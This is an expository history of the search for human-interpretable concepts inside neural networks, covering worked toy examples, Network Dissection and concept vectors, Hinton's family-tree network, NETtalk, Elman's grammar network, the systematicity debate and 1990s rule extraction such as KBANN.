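# The search for human-interpretable concepts inside neural networks: history and motivation

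## What does it mean to find a concept inside a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "zebra", through a long series of simple calculations. Engineers supply labelled examples instead of writing rules for telling a zebra from a cow, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until most of its answers are right. The finished network may work well even though nobody, including its makers, can say what these numbers stand for. Since the 1980s, researchers have searched the numbers for concepts, meaning properties or categories that people can recognise and name, such as "striped", "wheel" or "positive sentiment". Some want to know how such systems work, and others want grounds for trusting or correcting them.

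### A small classifier

Take a network that sorts photographs into four classes: zebra, tiger, lion and cow. Each photograph is 64 pixels wide and 64 high with three colour values per pixel, so the input is a list of 12,288 numbers. These numbers pass through layers of units, or artificial neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice of function replaces negative totals with zero:

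a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. Hidden units are those in neither the input nor the output. Training changes only the weights and constants, adjusting each to reduce errors on the labelled photographs. The labels are animal names, with none for stripes, and no engineer specifies what a hidden unit should do.

Suppose the last hidden layer has just two units, A and B. If a photograph produces 4 in A and 1 in B, the layer's activation vector is (4, 1), which is also a point on a sheet of graph paper. The output units compute the four class scores from that point alone. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, so the points lie in a space with that many dimensions, but the geometry works the same way. (In the convolutional networks common in image work, researchers usually count a whole filter as one unit. A filter is a small pattern detector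 that the network applies at every position in the image, so it produces a map of activations.)

The table uses invented activations (A, B) for three versions of the network to show where "striped" could be in this layer. All three versions can tell the four animals apart.

| Photograph | Stripes in one unit | Stripes along a direction | Stripes with no straight cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | (4, 0) | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |
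| Tiger | (4, 4) | (1, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Lion | (0, 4) | (2, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Cow | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 4) |

In the one-unit version, A is high for both striped animals and zero for the others, so "striped" is A. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how closely single filters match concepts in this way. For each filter, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top half per cent, then compared those regions with the ones people had labelled "wheel", "grass" and so on, across 1,197 concepts. A filter counted as a detector for a concept when the overlap exceeded 4 per cent of the two regions' combined area. This threshold is lenient, but they report that changing it did not affect the ranking of networks.

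In the direction version, neither unit alone separates the striped animals from the plain ones. A is higher for the lion than for the tiger, and B is higher for the cow than for the zebra. But A + B equals 5 for both striped animals and 2 for both plain ones. A weighted combination of units, such as this sum, is a direction in the layer.

In the last column, no direction separates the striped animals from the plain ones. Suppose some weighted sum put both striped animals above a threshold and both plain ones below it. Then the zebra's and tiger's sums together would exceed the lion's and cow's together. But both pairs of points add up to (4, 4), so the two totals are always equal. "Striped" is still there in a sense, since it means "A and B agree". Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, use the same four animals to argue that we shouldn't expect a straight line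 to separate the concept, because training rewards the network for separating tigers from lions and never gives it the label "striped". They propose representing a concept by a region with curved borders instead. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, point out that this makes the link between concept and activations harder to interpret.

How often a linear boundary picks out a concept is an empirical question. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), counts the success of simple linear methods across many models as support for the view that some concepts lie along directions in a network's activation space. It also lists well-documented exceptions and treats the idea as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

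### Local and distributed representation

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart defined the terms for these cases in *Distributed Representations* (1986). A local representation uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. Hinton and his colleagues conceded that a pattern seems harder to name than a single unit, and much of the later trouble with finding concepts comes from this difficulty.

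The two terms describe a relation. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe a distributed representation as a many-to-many relation between two things, such as concepts and neurons. Calling something "distributed" is like calling an object "moving", in that one has to say relative to what. In the direction version of the classifier, "striped" is distributed over A and B, but if the graph paper is turned by 45 degrees so that one axis runs along A + B, "striped" lies on a single axis.

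That raises the doubt that any axis might look meaningful to someone searching for meaning, not just the axes of single units. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying random rotations to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, which has 256 filters in that layer. With a matching change in the next layer, the rotations leave the network's outputs the same. But they reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80 per cent, so the original units matched a wider range of concepts than random axes did.

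Single filters were not sufficient, however. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared the best single filter for each concept with a learned weighted combination of filters. The combinations did better on average, by as much as four times for some colours, and many filters helped to encode several concepts. Fong and Vedaldi also argue that some sharing is unavoidable because a layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts in a complex scene. A filter can therefore line up with a concept and still encode only part of it.

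### What counts as a concept

Researchers disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) admit that a precise definition is not easy and instead list three desired properties. Meaningfulness requires that an example of the concept mean something on its own, and much the same thing to different people. A patch of striped hide meets this requirement, but a single pixel may not. Coherency requires that examples look alike and differ from examples of other concepts. Importance requires that the concept's presence be necessary for correctly predicting a class. Unlike the other two properties, importance depends on the prediction task as well as the concept, since "grass" is meaningful and coherent whether or not a classifier needs it.

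According to Lee and colleagues, the most common definition of a concept in computer vision is a notion that people can describe in natural language, such as an entry in the lexical database WordNet ("ear", "fluffy") or a combination ("fluffy ear"). This definition is easy to apply but explains little about how concepts relate to each other. Research on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit statements, treats a concept as a logical predicate, which is true or false of an object and has fixed relations to other predicates. If a head is part of a person, for example, detecting a head should imply a person. By this stricter definition, a network with units for "zebra" and "animal" has not fully learned either concept if the "zebra" unit can be active while the "animal" unit is inactive. Lee and colleagues favour this approach and note that few people have tried it.

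*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines a concept as a set of sentences and a set of objects, where each set determines the other. By this definition, "red" and the Latin "rubrum" express the same concept because they apply to the same objects. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, define a concept as a vector in the network that represents the activations of relevant inputs. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found the usage so varied that they sorted it into four types. For a bird classifier, these would be an attribute that people define in advance ("beak"), a cluster of images that the network treats as similar (green birds), a representative piece of a training image (one hooked beak), and a phrase from a written description ("a bird with bright feathers").

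The sharpest disagreement about what counts as a concept is over whether people must be able to understand it. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, which allows for non-human concepts. Barez and colleagues likewise define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) goes furthest, defining a neuron's concept as whatever information activates it and deliberately not requiring that a person could interpret that information.

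The definition of a concept determines what a search can find. If a concept is whatever activates a neuron, every network contains concepts by definition, and finding one is no achievement. If a concept must have a name, a search can fail, so success is informative, but the searcher will miss anything for which no word exists. A definition between these two can require that a concept be understandable without requiring that it have a name. A user survey in *FaCT* (2025) asked people to rate 46 collections of images by how clearly each showed a single understandable concept, and its instructions warned that some concepts are easy to see but hard to put into a word.

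*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes an interpretation as a function g from one vector space, Eₘ, to another, Eₕ. The state of the machine is a point in Eₘ, whose axes are quantities such as pixel values and activations. The axes of Eₕ are the concepts people use. If g is linear, the interpretation is linear. In the direction version of the classifier, one component of g is the sum A + B, which maps the point (4, 1) to 5 on the "striped" axis of Eₕ.

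Kim and colleagues accept that g may leave some of the machine's state unexplained and cannot cover every human concept. Nobody can write down the axes of Eₕ, so the researchers represent a concept with a set of examples, in some experiments only 30 pictures from a search engine, and find the direction that separates those from random pictures. Their test, TCAV, then measures whether moving along that direction raises a class's score. How well the direction represents the human concept therefore depends on which examples somebody chose.

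### Readable, used, understood

"The network has the concept *striped*" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

Finding a concept can mean that an observer can read it from the network's activations. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a concept such as "striped" from the activation vector. A successful probe is evidence that the activations contain this information, but *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that the probe may have learned something that merely correlates with the target. If every striped animal in the probe's training photographs stood in bright sun, the probe may be detecting brightness. The paper also notes that a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is absent. The probe has to be simple because the raw pixels already contain the information needed to identify stripes, so a powerful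 enough probe could predict "striped" from the input without any processing by the network.

Finding a concept in a network can mean showing that the network uses it, not just that a probe can detect it. Suppose the classifier had an extra unit, C, that output 1 for every striped animal and 0 for the rest, and that every weight leading out of C were zero. A probe would find "striped" in C, but deleting C would not change any of the classifier's answers. Real systems show milder versions of this. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work showing that language models encode grammatical properties their task does not require. They find the same gap in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many brain areas, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Some theorists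 would not call C a representation at all. *Use and usability* (2026), which is mainly about brains, argues that information may not count as a representation if no other part of the system receives it.

To show that a network uses a candidate representation of a concept, researchers have to change or remove it and see whether the output changes as expected. Freiesleben's definition includes this test. He holds that a part of a model represents a concept only if it is active for instances of the concept and tampering with it disturbs the concept's role in the prediction. Barez and colleagues similarly reserve the word "feature" for a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on how the network expresses it. Interventions can also mislead. Hu and colleagues describe language models in which later components partly compensate when researchers disable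 an earlier one, so a small effect does not prove that the disabled part was unused.

Finally, finding a concept can mean that people understand what was found. A label on a unit does not guarantee this. Bau and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most strongly activated a unit and asked whether a given phrase described them. For units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that earlier raters had found interpretable, people accepted the automatic label 71 per cent of the time and a human-written label 91 per cent of the time. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining language models, sets a harder standard. A user should be able to predict the concept's activation from the input, and then the output from the concept activations. "Striped" is clear to someone who knows only that A + B equals 5, but it explains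 only half of the decision because it narrows the answer to zebra or tiger and no further.

### Explaining a finished network or building an understandable one

All of this assumes a network that already exists. Kim and colleagues describe a choice between working only with models that are interpretable from the start and processing a finished model to extract some insight. Explaining a finished network, which researchers call "post hoc" explanation, lets its owner keep a model that works, but the explanation may not match what happens inside it.

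The alternative is to build the concepts in deliberately, as in a concept bottleneck model. An engineer could rebuild the animal classifier so that one layer has a unit each for "striped", "maned" and "horned", train those units on photographs labelled with these properties, and make the final answer depend only on them. This largely settles whether the network uses the named units. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, see such models as a return to the local representations of early neural network research. But somebody must choose the concepts and label the training photographs beforehand, and the model will not reveal a concept that nobody thought to include. The "striped" unit may also learn to carry other useful information, so its name may not fully describe its content.

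### Timeline of the main approaches

- 1986: Geoffrey Hinton trains a small network on family trees and finds hidden units that track properties such as generation.
- 1990s: Researchers convert trained networks into if-then rules, decision trees and finite-state machines.
- 2009: Computer-vision groups train classifiers for attributes such as "has stripes" and use them to recognise objects.
- 2013–2014: Visualisations show what activates the hidden units of deep image networks, and saliency maps show which pixels influence the output.
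- 2015–2019: Language researchers use probes to read grammar and meaning from activations.
- 2017: Network Dissection matches single units to labelled concepts, and concept activation vectors match directions to them.
- 2019: Automatic methods extract candidate concepts from a network without a list prepared in advance.
- 2020: Concept bottleneck models make a network predict named concepts before its answer.
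- 2023–2024: Sparse autoencoders split the activations of language models into millions of candidate concepts.
- 2024–2026: Researchers use language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

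## Did the first researchers to train hidden units expect to find concepts in them?

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a small network on the facts of two family trees and examined what its hidden units had learned to represent. He found it "initially surprising" that none of the six units for people encoded whether a person was male or female. So he expected to find particular concepts. He did not expect each person to have their own unit, for reasons that go back to a disagreement about brains.

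### One cell or a pattern of cells

Hinton cited a 1972 paper by Horace Barlow, a physiologist who studied vision, as an example of the view that each concept has a single unit. Barlow proposed in his "neuron doctrine" that perceiving something corresponds to activity in a few of the brain's many high-level cells, each representing something about as complex as what a word names.

The popular version of this idea is the "grandmother cell", which responds only to one's grandmother. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the name to a story that Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a surgeon removes some 18,000 cells that respond only to a patient's mother. The patient can then remember a red dress that walked around the house but not who wore it, and the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells. Barlow rejected the one-cell version because he thought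 a single cell could not capture the many aspects of a percept. He proposed a small number of "cardinal" cells instead, so Hinton's label fits the popular idea better than Barlow's.

Hinton linked each view to a theory of meaning. If a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, the natural network has one unit per concept, with no internal structure, and the connections between units represent the relations. If a concept is a set of features, the natural network has a unit for each feature, and the concept is a pattern of activity over all of them.

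In a network with one unit per concept, some unit would be active only for grandmother, and destroying it would remove her without affecting the concepts of other family members. With distributed patterns, any unit active for grandmother would also be active for other people, perhaps all the old ones. Similar people would have similar patterns, and losing one unit would slightly degrade many concepts.

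The two schemes also differ in how they learn. Hinton and colleagues imagine a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If the pattern for gorillas overlaps with the one for chimpanzees, the same changes to the connections make the network more likely to infer that gorillas like onions too. In a network with a separate unit for each animal, learning about chimpanzees doesn't change the gorilla unit's connections, so generalising requires an extra mechanism.

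Recordings from real brains fell between these views. In the early 1970s Gross and his colleagues found cells in monkeys that fired selectively for faces or hands. But even the most selective face cells usually respond to several faces, some more weakly than others, which suggests that groups of cells represent a face together.

### The family-tree network

Earlier demonstrations of distributed patterns had a weakness, which was that the experimenter chose the patterns. If someone gives chimpanzees and gorillas similar patterns, it isn't surprising that the network treats them alike. Hinton wanted the network to arrive at the patterns itself, and the method that made this possible was back-propagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, presented in *Nature*. It starts from a measure of total error:

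E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

Here y is the activation of an output unit, d is the activation it should have had, and the sum covers every output unit and every training example. The procedure works backwards from the output layer to calculate how a small change in each weight would change E, then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces E. The formula has no term for the hidden units, so they can represent whatever helps reduce E.

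The training material described an English family and an Italian family of 12 people each. The two family trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. Together they contained 104 facts, each using one of 12 relations (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece). Given "Colin" and "aunt", for example, the network had to activate the output units for both of Colin's aunts.

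Each of the 24 people had one input unit, and only one of these was on at a time. Every pair of people was therefore equally similar at the input, which did not indicate that Colin was more like his sister Charlotte than like an Italian grandfather. The 24 inputs fed a layer of six hidden units, and the inputs for the 12 relations fed six others. Both groups fed a central layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of six and then 24 output units, one per person.

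With only six units for 24 people, the layer could not use a grandmother-cell scheme, in which each person has their own unit. The open question was which features the six units would pick out. The units were unusually easy to interpret because only one of the 24 inputs was on at a time, so the weight from "Colin" to a hidden unit determined how strongly Colin activated it. Hinton could draw a unit's 24 weights as black and white rectangles and see at once which people turned it on.

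Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as their Italian counterpart, and the network could use what it learned about one family for the other. Unit 2 coded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one. Unit 6 coded which branch of the family a person belonged to. Neither the inputs nor the outputs labeled people by generation or branch.

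Hinton thought the network did not encode the sex of the person asked about because the task did not require it. Each of the 12 relation words determines the sex of the answer; an aunt, for example, is always female. Colin and Charlotte have the same parents, aunts and uncles, so the network can answer questions about those relatives without encoding which of the two is the boy. One of the six relation units encoded only the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that adding a relation such as "spouse", where the answer's sex depends on the person asked about, would have made the network more likely to encode that person's sex. This explanation is plausible, but he did not report training a network with "spouse" to test it.

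He also described how a feature such as generation could be useful. A unit in the central layer might become active whenever the person is old and the relation links people of the same age, as "husband" does in these families. The unit could then favour old people in the output. He called such a step a micro-inference. It applies to many facts, so it uses a unit more efficiently than storing one fact would.

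To see whether the network had learned regularities or only memorised facts, Hinton trained it on 100 of the 104 facts and tested it on the other four. He did this twice from different random starting weights, and one network got all four right while the other got three. The *Nature* article mentions only a network that got all four. Eight test answers are not many, but a network that had learned only simple associations between people would have done badly on them, because each person in a test question had never appeared with the correct answer during training and had appeared with other answers. The outputs also showed a slight tendency to activate the right person's counterpart in the other family, which fits with the two families sharing most of their representation.

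Hinton took this success as evidence that the network's internal structure agreed with the structure people see in a family. He admitted that he knew of no general theory of how a network should generalise from a set of examples, so he could only show that the results were sensible in a particular case.

### What a unit "means"

The network was clearer partly because Hinton added a step "to make it easier to interpret the weights". After every update, he shrank each weight by 0.2 per cent. A weight could stay large only if training kept enlarging it, so its final size showed how useful it was for reducing the error. Without this "weight decay", the network reached negligible error after 573 passes through the examples. The weights Hinton displayed came from 1,500 passes with weight decay.

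Weight decay complicates counting concepts, because training with it sometimes produced two units with nearly the same weights where one would have been enough. Weight decay is equivalent to penalising the sum of the squared weights, and replacing one weight w with two weights of half the size halves the penalty, since (½w)² + (½w)² = ½w².

Hinton was also careful about the word "means". To avoid what he called awkward questions about whether the network understood "old", he suggested simply listing the people for whom a unit is active. Each unit then divides the 24 people into two groups, and a good set of units is one whose divisions make the regularities easy to express. (Unit 2, with its three levels of activation, shows that this is a simplification.)

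There are more than eight million ways to divide 24 people into two groups, and only a few match terms people use to describe families. It is therefore striking that some units came so close to nationality, generation and branch of the family. But Hinton interpreted only three of the six units this way, and he chose them by looking at the weights of a trained network. He did not disable unit 2 to see whether the network began confusing generations. There is still fairly good indirect evidence that the units mattered, because all the network's information about the person in the question had to pass through those six units.

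The six units are a distributed code for people, since "Colin" is a pattern over all of them, but they are close to a local code for generation and branch. Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, described what a network learns as a numerical solution to the problem of choosing between local and distributed representations. On this view, researchers did not have to choose in advance, because they could train a network and examine the representation it learned.

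### Groups of units in NETtalk

The next well-known network, NETtalk, was harder to interpret. Sejnowski and Rosenberg described it in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987). It received seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. The version they analysed had 80 hidden units and got 95 per cent of the sounds right on 1,000 common words.

For a typical input, about 20 per cent of the hidden units were highly active and most of the others were nearly silent. This put the code somewhere between a local one and one in which every unit helps represent every input. One unit responded only to vowels, and a few others were as easy to describe, but most were involved in more than one regularity.

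Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore studied the whole layer. For each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat", they averaged each hidden unit's activation, which gave 79 lists of 80 numbers. Then they applied hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar lists into groups, then joins those groups into larger ones until all of them form a single tree. The deepest split in the tree completely separated vowels from consonants. Vowel pairings grouped mainly by letter, while consonant pairings grouped more by similarity of sound.

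Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starting weights. The final weights were completely different, and they could not match units in one network with units doing the same job in another. Yet the analysis produced the same trees, apart from some details. They concluded that the stable properties of a network belong to groups of units, and suggested that the same might be true of the brain.

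The split between vowels and consonants is less of a discovery than Hinton's generations, because the correct answers used to train NETtalk already contained much of the distinction. Its output units stood for features of speech such as "voiced", "nasal" and vowel height, which describe vowels and consonants in different terms. Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist in San Diego, found a better example of categories a network wasn't taught when he trained one to predict the next word in short sentences. Each word entered the network as an arbitrary code, yet clustering the hidden activations separated nouns from verbs and animate nouns from inanimate ones.

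Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, also used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying variables behind many measurements. He did this because NETtalk performed well but little was known about which regularities it had learned.

Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski also wanted to know what their hidden units had learned. In 1988 they trained networks to tell the sonar echo of a metal cylinder from that of a rock, then examined the weights between the inputs and the hidden units to identify the signal features that particular units detected. They tested three trained people as well, who classified between 88 and 97 per cent of 100 echoes correctly. The comparison with the networks is imperfect because the listeners may have used information in the raw signal that was missing from the networks' data. The sonar features were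 harder to name than those in the family-tree network, because most people have no everyday words for the parts of an echo.

### Directions in a grammar network

Clustering shows which activations resemble each other, but not how they change as a network processes a sentence. Elman (1991) needed to track those changes in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*. His network again predicted the next word, this time in sentences with nested clauses, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". After each word, the network copied the activations of its 70 hidden units and fed them back in with the next word, which gave it a form of memory.

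Elman saw no guarantee that the properties he cared about would line up with single units, so he used principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. For 70 units, this gives 70 new axes, each a direction like A + B in the animal classifier.

The second axis tracked whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had appeared in training. The network's positions on this axis for the two sentences stayed apart through the identical words in the middle and came together at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer mattered. Other axes separated nouns from verbs, subjects from objects, and verbs that need an object from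 those that cannot take one. A clause inside another clause followed a path similar to that of the main clause, but in a shifted position. This stopped working after about three levels of nesting.

Elman chose which axes to display after looking at them, and 70 axes can be plotted in 2,415 different pairs. Principal components also show where activations vary, but the network may not use that variation. Elman did not test this by changing a position on an axis and checking whether the predicted verb changed. Within these limits, the agreement result is still convincing, because the separation lasted exactly as long as the grammar required it.

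The activations of Elman's network distinguished one nested clause from the next, which was more than the task needed in sentences where, according to Elman, the network could have treated each new clause as a repetition of the last. If networks sometimes represent things they have no use for, then Hinton's explanation for the missing concept of sex, that his network had no use for it, is incomplete. Hinton's network may have had less room for unneeded information than Elman's, because it had only six units for people, compared with Elman's 70 units, and its weights were constantly shrinking.

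### Symbols and the mind

Most of these researchers wanted to understand the mind. In 1989, Hinton gave two main reasons for studying such networks: they resemble the brain more closely than conventional computers do, so their principles might apply to it, and they suit hardware that performs many calculations at once. Rumelhart and colleagues cautioned that back-propagation, in its form at the time, was not a plausible model of learning in brains. Elman wanted to know what linguistic representations are like, and thought that a network with no built-in grammatical categories might suggest new theories. Neither Hinton nor Elman was trying to help users decide whether to trust a prediction. Barez and colleagues now count Hinton's and Elman's studies as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, although the work predates the name and had nothing to do with AI safety.

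Connectionists tried to explain thought with networks of simple units, so it mattered whether anything inside a network counted as a symbol. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism in their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They accepted that both connectionist and traditional theories give the mind internal representations, but argued that only the traditional ones have a "language of thought", in which symbols combine by rules as words combine into sentences.

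Fodor and Pylyshyn's central evidence was that thought is systematic. Anybody who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A system with sentence-like symbols has this ability because it can put the same parts in a different order. But in a network with one unit each for John, Mary and loving, both thoughts activate the same three units, so the active units don't show who loves whom. In a passage that Elman quotes, they say that specifying a thought requires saying both which concepts are active and how they are put together. If they are right, a researcher who correctly labelled every unit in such a network would still not know which thought it was representing.

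*Systematicity redux* describes the challenge as a dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain systematic thought, it is an inadequate theory of the mind. If it explains systematic thought by building a language of thought out of units, it offers no alternative to the traditional theory.

Hinton proposed separate groups of units for separate roles, so that John would have one pattern when he hits someone and another when he gets hit. He acknowledged that this leaves unclear how anyone knows both patterns refer to the same John, and suggested a further mechanism to translate each into a common form. Someone looking for the concept "John" in such a network would find several versions of it.

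In the best-known reply, Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist then at the University of Colorado, argued in 1988 that a network's behavior can be described exactly only at a "sub-symbolic" level, below that of ordinary concepts, and that descriptions in terms of concepts and rules are approximations. If so, it is normal for a unit not to match a named concept. In 1990 he used an operation called the tensor product to show how patterns of activity across units could still represent the structure of a sentence.

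A small example with invented numbers shows how it works. Let John be (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). To put a person in a role, multiply each number in the person's pattern by each number in the role's pattern, then add the results for everybody in the sentence:

- "John loves Mary": (1, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, −1) = (1, 1, 1, −1)
- "Mary loves John": (0, 0, 1, 1) + (1, −1, 0, 0) = (1, −1, 1, 1)

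The same four units now represent both thoughts with different patterns. We can find the lover in the first sentence by multiplying each half of the pattern by the lover role (1, 1), adding the products within that half, and dividing by two. The two halves give 1 and 0, the pattern for John. The same steps give (0, 1), the pattern for Mary, in the second sentence. No single unit stands for John or for being the lover, but anyone who knows the role patterns can recover both people exactly.

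Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that these parts are not actually present. The word "John" is physically there whenever the written sentence is, whereas an analyst has to calculate John's pattern from the sum. They argued that parts that are not present cannot cause anything. This is a version of the difference between information an observer can read from a network and information the network uses. The objection seems too strong as a claim about what networks can do, because recovering John takes only a weighted sum, which another layer of units could compute and pass on. That possibility doesn't establish whether a particular trained network does so.

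Several other researchers built networks to meet the challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether these models succeeded, partly because nobody had established how systematic people are. *Systematicity* presented psychological experiments, which gave strong evidence that people generalise in the way Fodor and Pylyshyn had described. In simulations, ordinary layered networks and simple recurrent networks like Elman's generalised less than the human subjects, but tensor-based networks overcame this limitation.

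## Why did researchers in the 1990s turn networks into rules?

Hinton and Elman studied networks to learn about the mind. Other researchers wanted hospitals and laboratories to use networks, and they were competing with expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules engineers had written with the help of specialists. Expert systems could justify their answers, and in the 1990s several groups tried to make networks do the same by converting them into rules.

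### What expert systems could explain

Researchers at Stanford developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives one of its rules: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a certainty of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. MYCIN's designers built every rule from a set of about 60 standard components and wrote an English template for each component, so the program could print any rule as a sentence.

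MYCIN also kept a record of its goals and the rules it had tried. When it requested a fact, such as whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY to see the current goal (finding the organism's category), the relevant facts already established, and the rule the program was trying to apply. Typing WHY again showed the next goal up, which was to identify the organism. Typing HOW showed which rule had led to an earlier conclusion, or that the doctor had supplied the fact.

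Doctors valued medical programs that could explain their decisions. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for such programs from −2 to 2. The ability to explain decisions ranked first, with an average of 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked second to last, at −0.45. More than half of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing, so they were probably more interested in computers than most. But the groups of physicians that differed elsewhere in the survey did not show those differences in their ratings of the requirements.

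A doctor could learn from MYCIN's explanations which rule the program had used, but not why the rule was true. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that MYCIN's rules were shortcuts derived from deeper models of disease, which the program did not contain.

A network trained to diagnose disease could not explain its diagnoses, because it had only a list of weights linking symptoms to diagnosis. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that networks might never reach their full potential without some way to explain their outputs. Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, gave another reason for wanting rules. Engineers found it hard to get rules from human experts, and a network that had learned from examples might supply them instead.

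Baron describes an early attempt by Stephen Gallant, whose medical network had units for symptoms, diseases and treatments. To explain a conclusion, Gallant's program listed the units that supported it, starting with the largest weight, and stopped when the listed weights added up to more than all the remaining ones, so that nothing left off the list could have reversed the conclusion. Doctors judged the resulting rules reasonable. The method worked partly because the units already had medical names.

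Saito and Nakano looked for rules that led directly from inputs to outputs in networks whose hidden units had no names. They allowed at most four conditions per rule and still got more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik (1993) remark in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* that such a method "may drown researchers in a sea of rules".

### Naming the hidden units before training

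Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, at the University of Wisconsin, gave the hidden units names before training began. Their system, KBANN, starts with rules that an expert believes to be roughly right. Suppose that an expert on animals supplies two (the animals here are invented):

- It is a zebra if it is striped and horse-shaped.
- It is horse-shaped if it has hooves, a mane and a long face.

"Horse-shaped" is an intermediate conclusion, so KBANN creates a hidden unit for it. The unit gets strong links from "hooves", "mane" and "long face", and very weak links from other inputs in case they turn out to matter. If each strong link has a weight of 4 and the unit's threshold is 10, the unit becomes active only when all three features are present, since 3 × 4 = 12 but 2 × 4 = 8. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules.

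Ordinary back-propagation then trains the network on labelled examples. Suppose many zebras in these examples stand in long grass that hides their hooves. After training, the three strong links have weights of about 6.1, four other links have weights of about 1.1, and the threshold is 10.9. These numbers come from an illustration in an earlier paper by Towell and Shavlik, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*.

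To turn the unit back into a rule, their method groups links with similar weights and treats all the links in a group as interchangeable. It then checks which groups can make a difference:

- One strong link and all four weak ones: 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5, which is below the threshold.
- Two strong links and no weak ones: 2 × 6.1 = 12.2, which is above it.

The weak links can never change whether the unit is active, so the method drops them. The new rule is that an animal is horse-shaped if it has at least two of hooves, a mane and a long face. This is an M-of-N rule, with M = 2 and N = 3. Real units are less simple, so the full method also removes groups that make no difference on any training example and retrains the thresholds to compensate for its approximations.

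M-of-N rules are much more compact than ordinary "and" rules. Expressing "2 of 3" takes three ordinary rules, one for each pair, and "5 of 10" takes 252. For one biological network, an algorithm that looked only for ordinary rules produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions in total.

### Rules for reading DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on promoters, short stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. They took rules from the biological literature that required a promoter to satisfy both "contact" and "conformation". Contact required particular bases (the letters A, C, G and T) in two regions called minus-35 and minus-10, and conformation described the twist of the DNA. The rules were so strict that they rejected all 106 test sequences, half of which were promoters.

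The rules extracted from the trained networks classified new sequences about as accurately as the networks themselves, and significantly better than rules from the other methods tested. In the second task, finding splice junctions (the points where cells cut out superfluous DNA), the extracted rules were again as accurate as the networks, but so were two methods that learned rules without using a network. Extracting rules from a network therefore improved accuracy in only one of the two tasks.

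Researchers could also learn about biology from the promoter rules. The trained network did not use "conformation", and other learning systems dropped or rarely used the conformation rules, so this was probably a property of the data. The new rules also accepted imperfect matches. Towell and Shavlik suggest a physical reason for this: a protein can attach to DNA at several points and may not need all of them.

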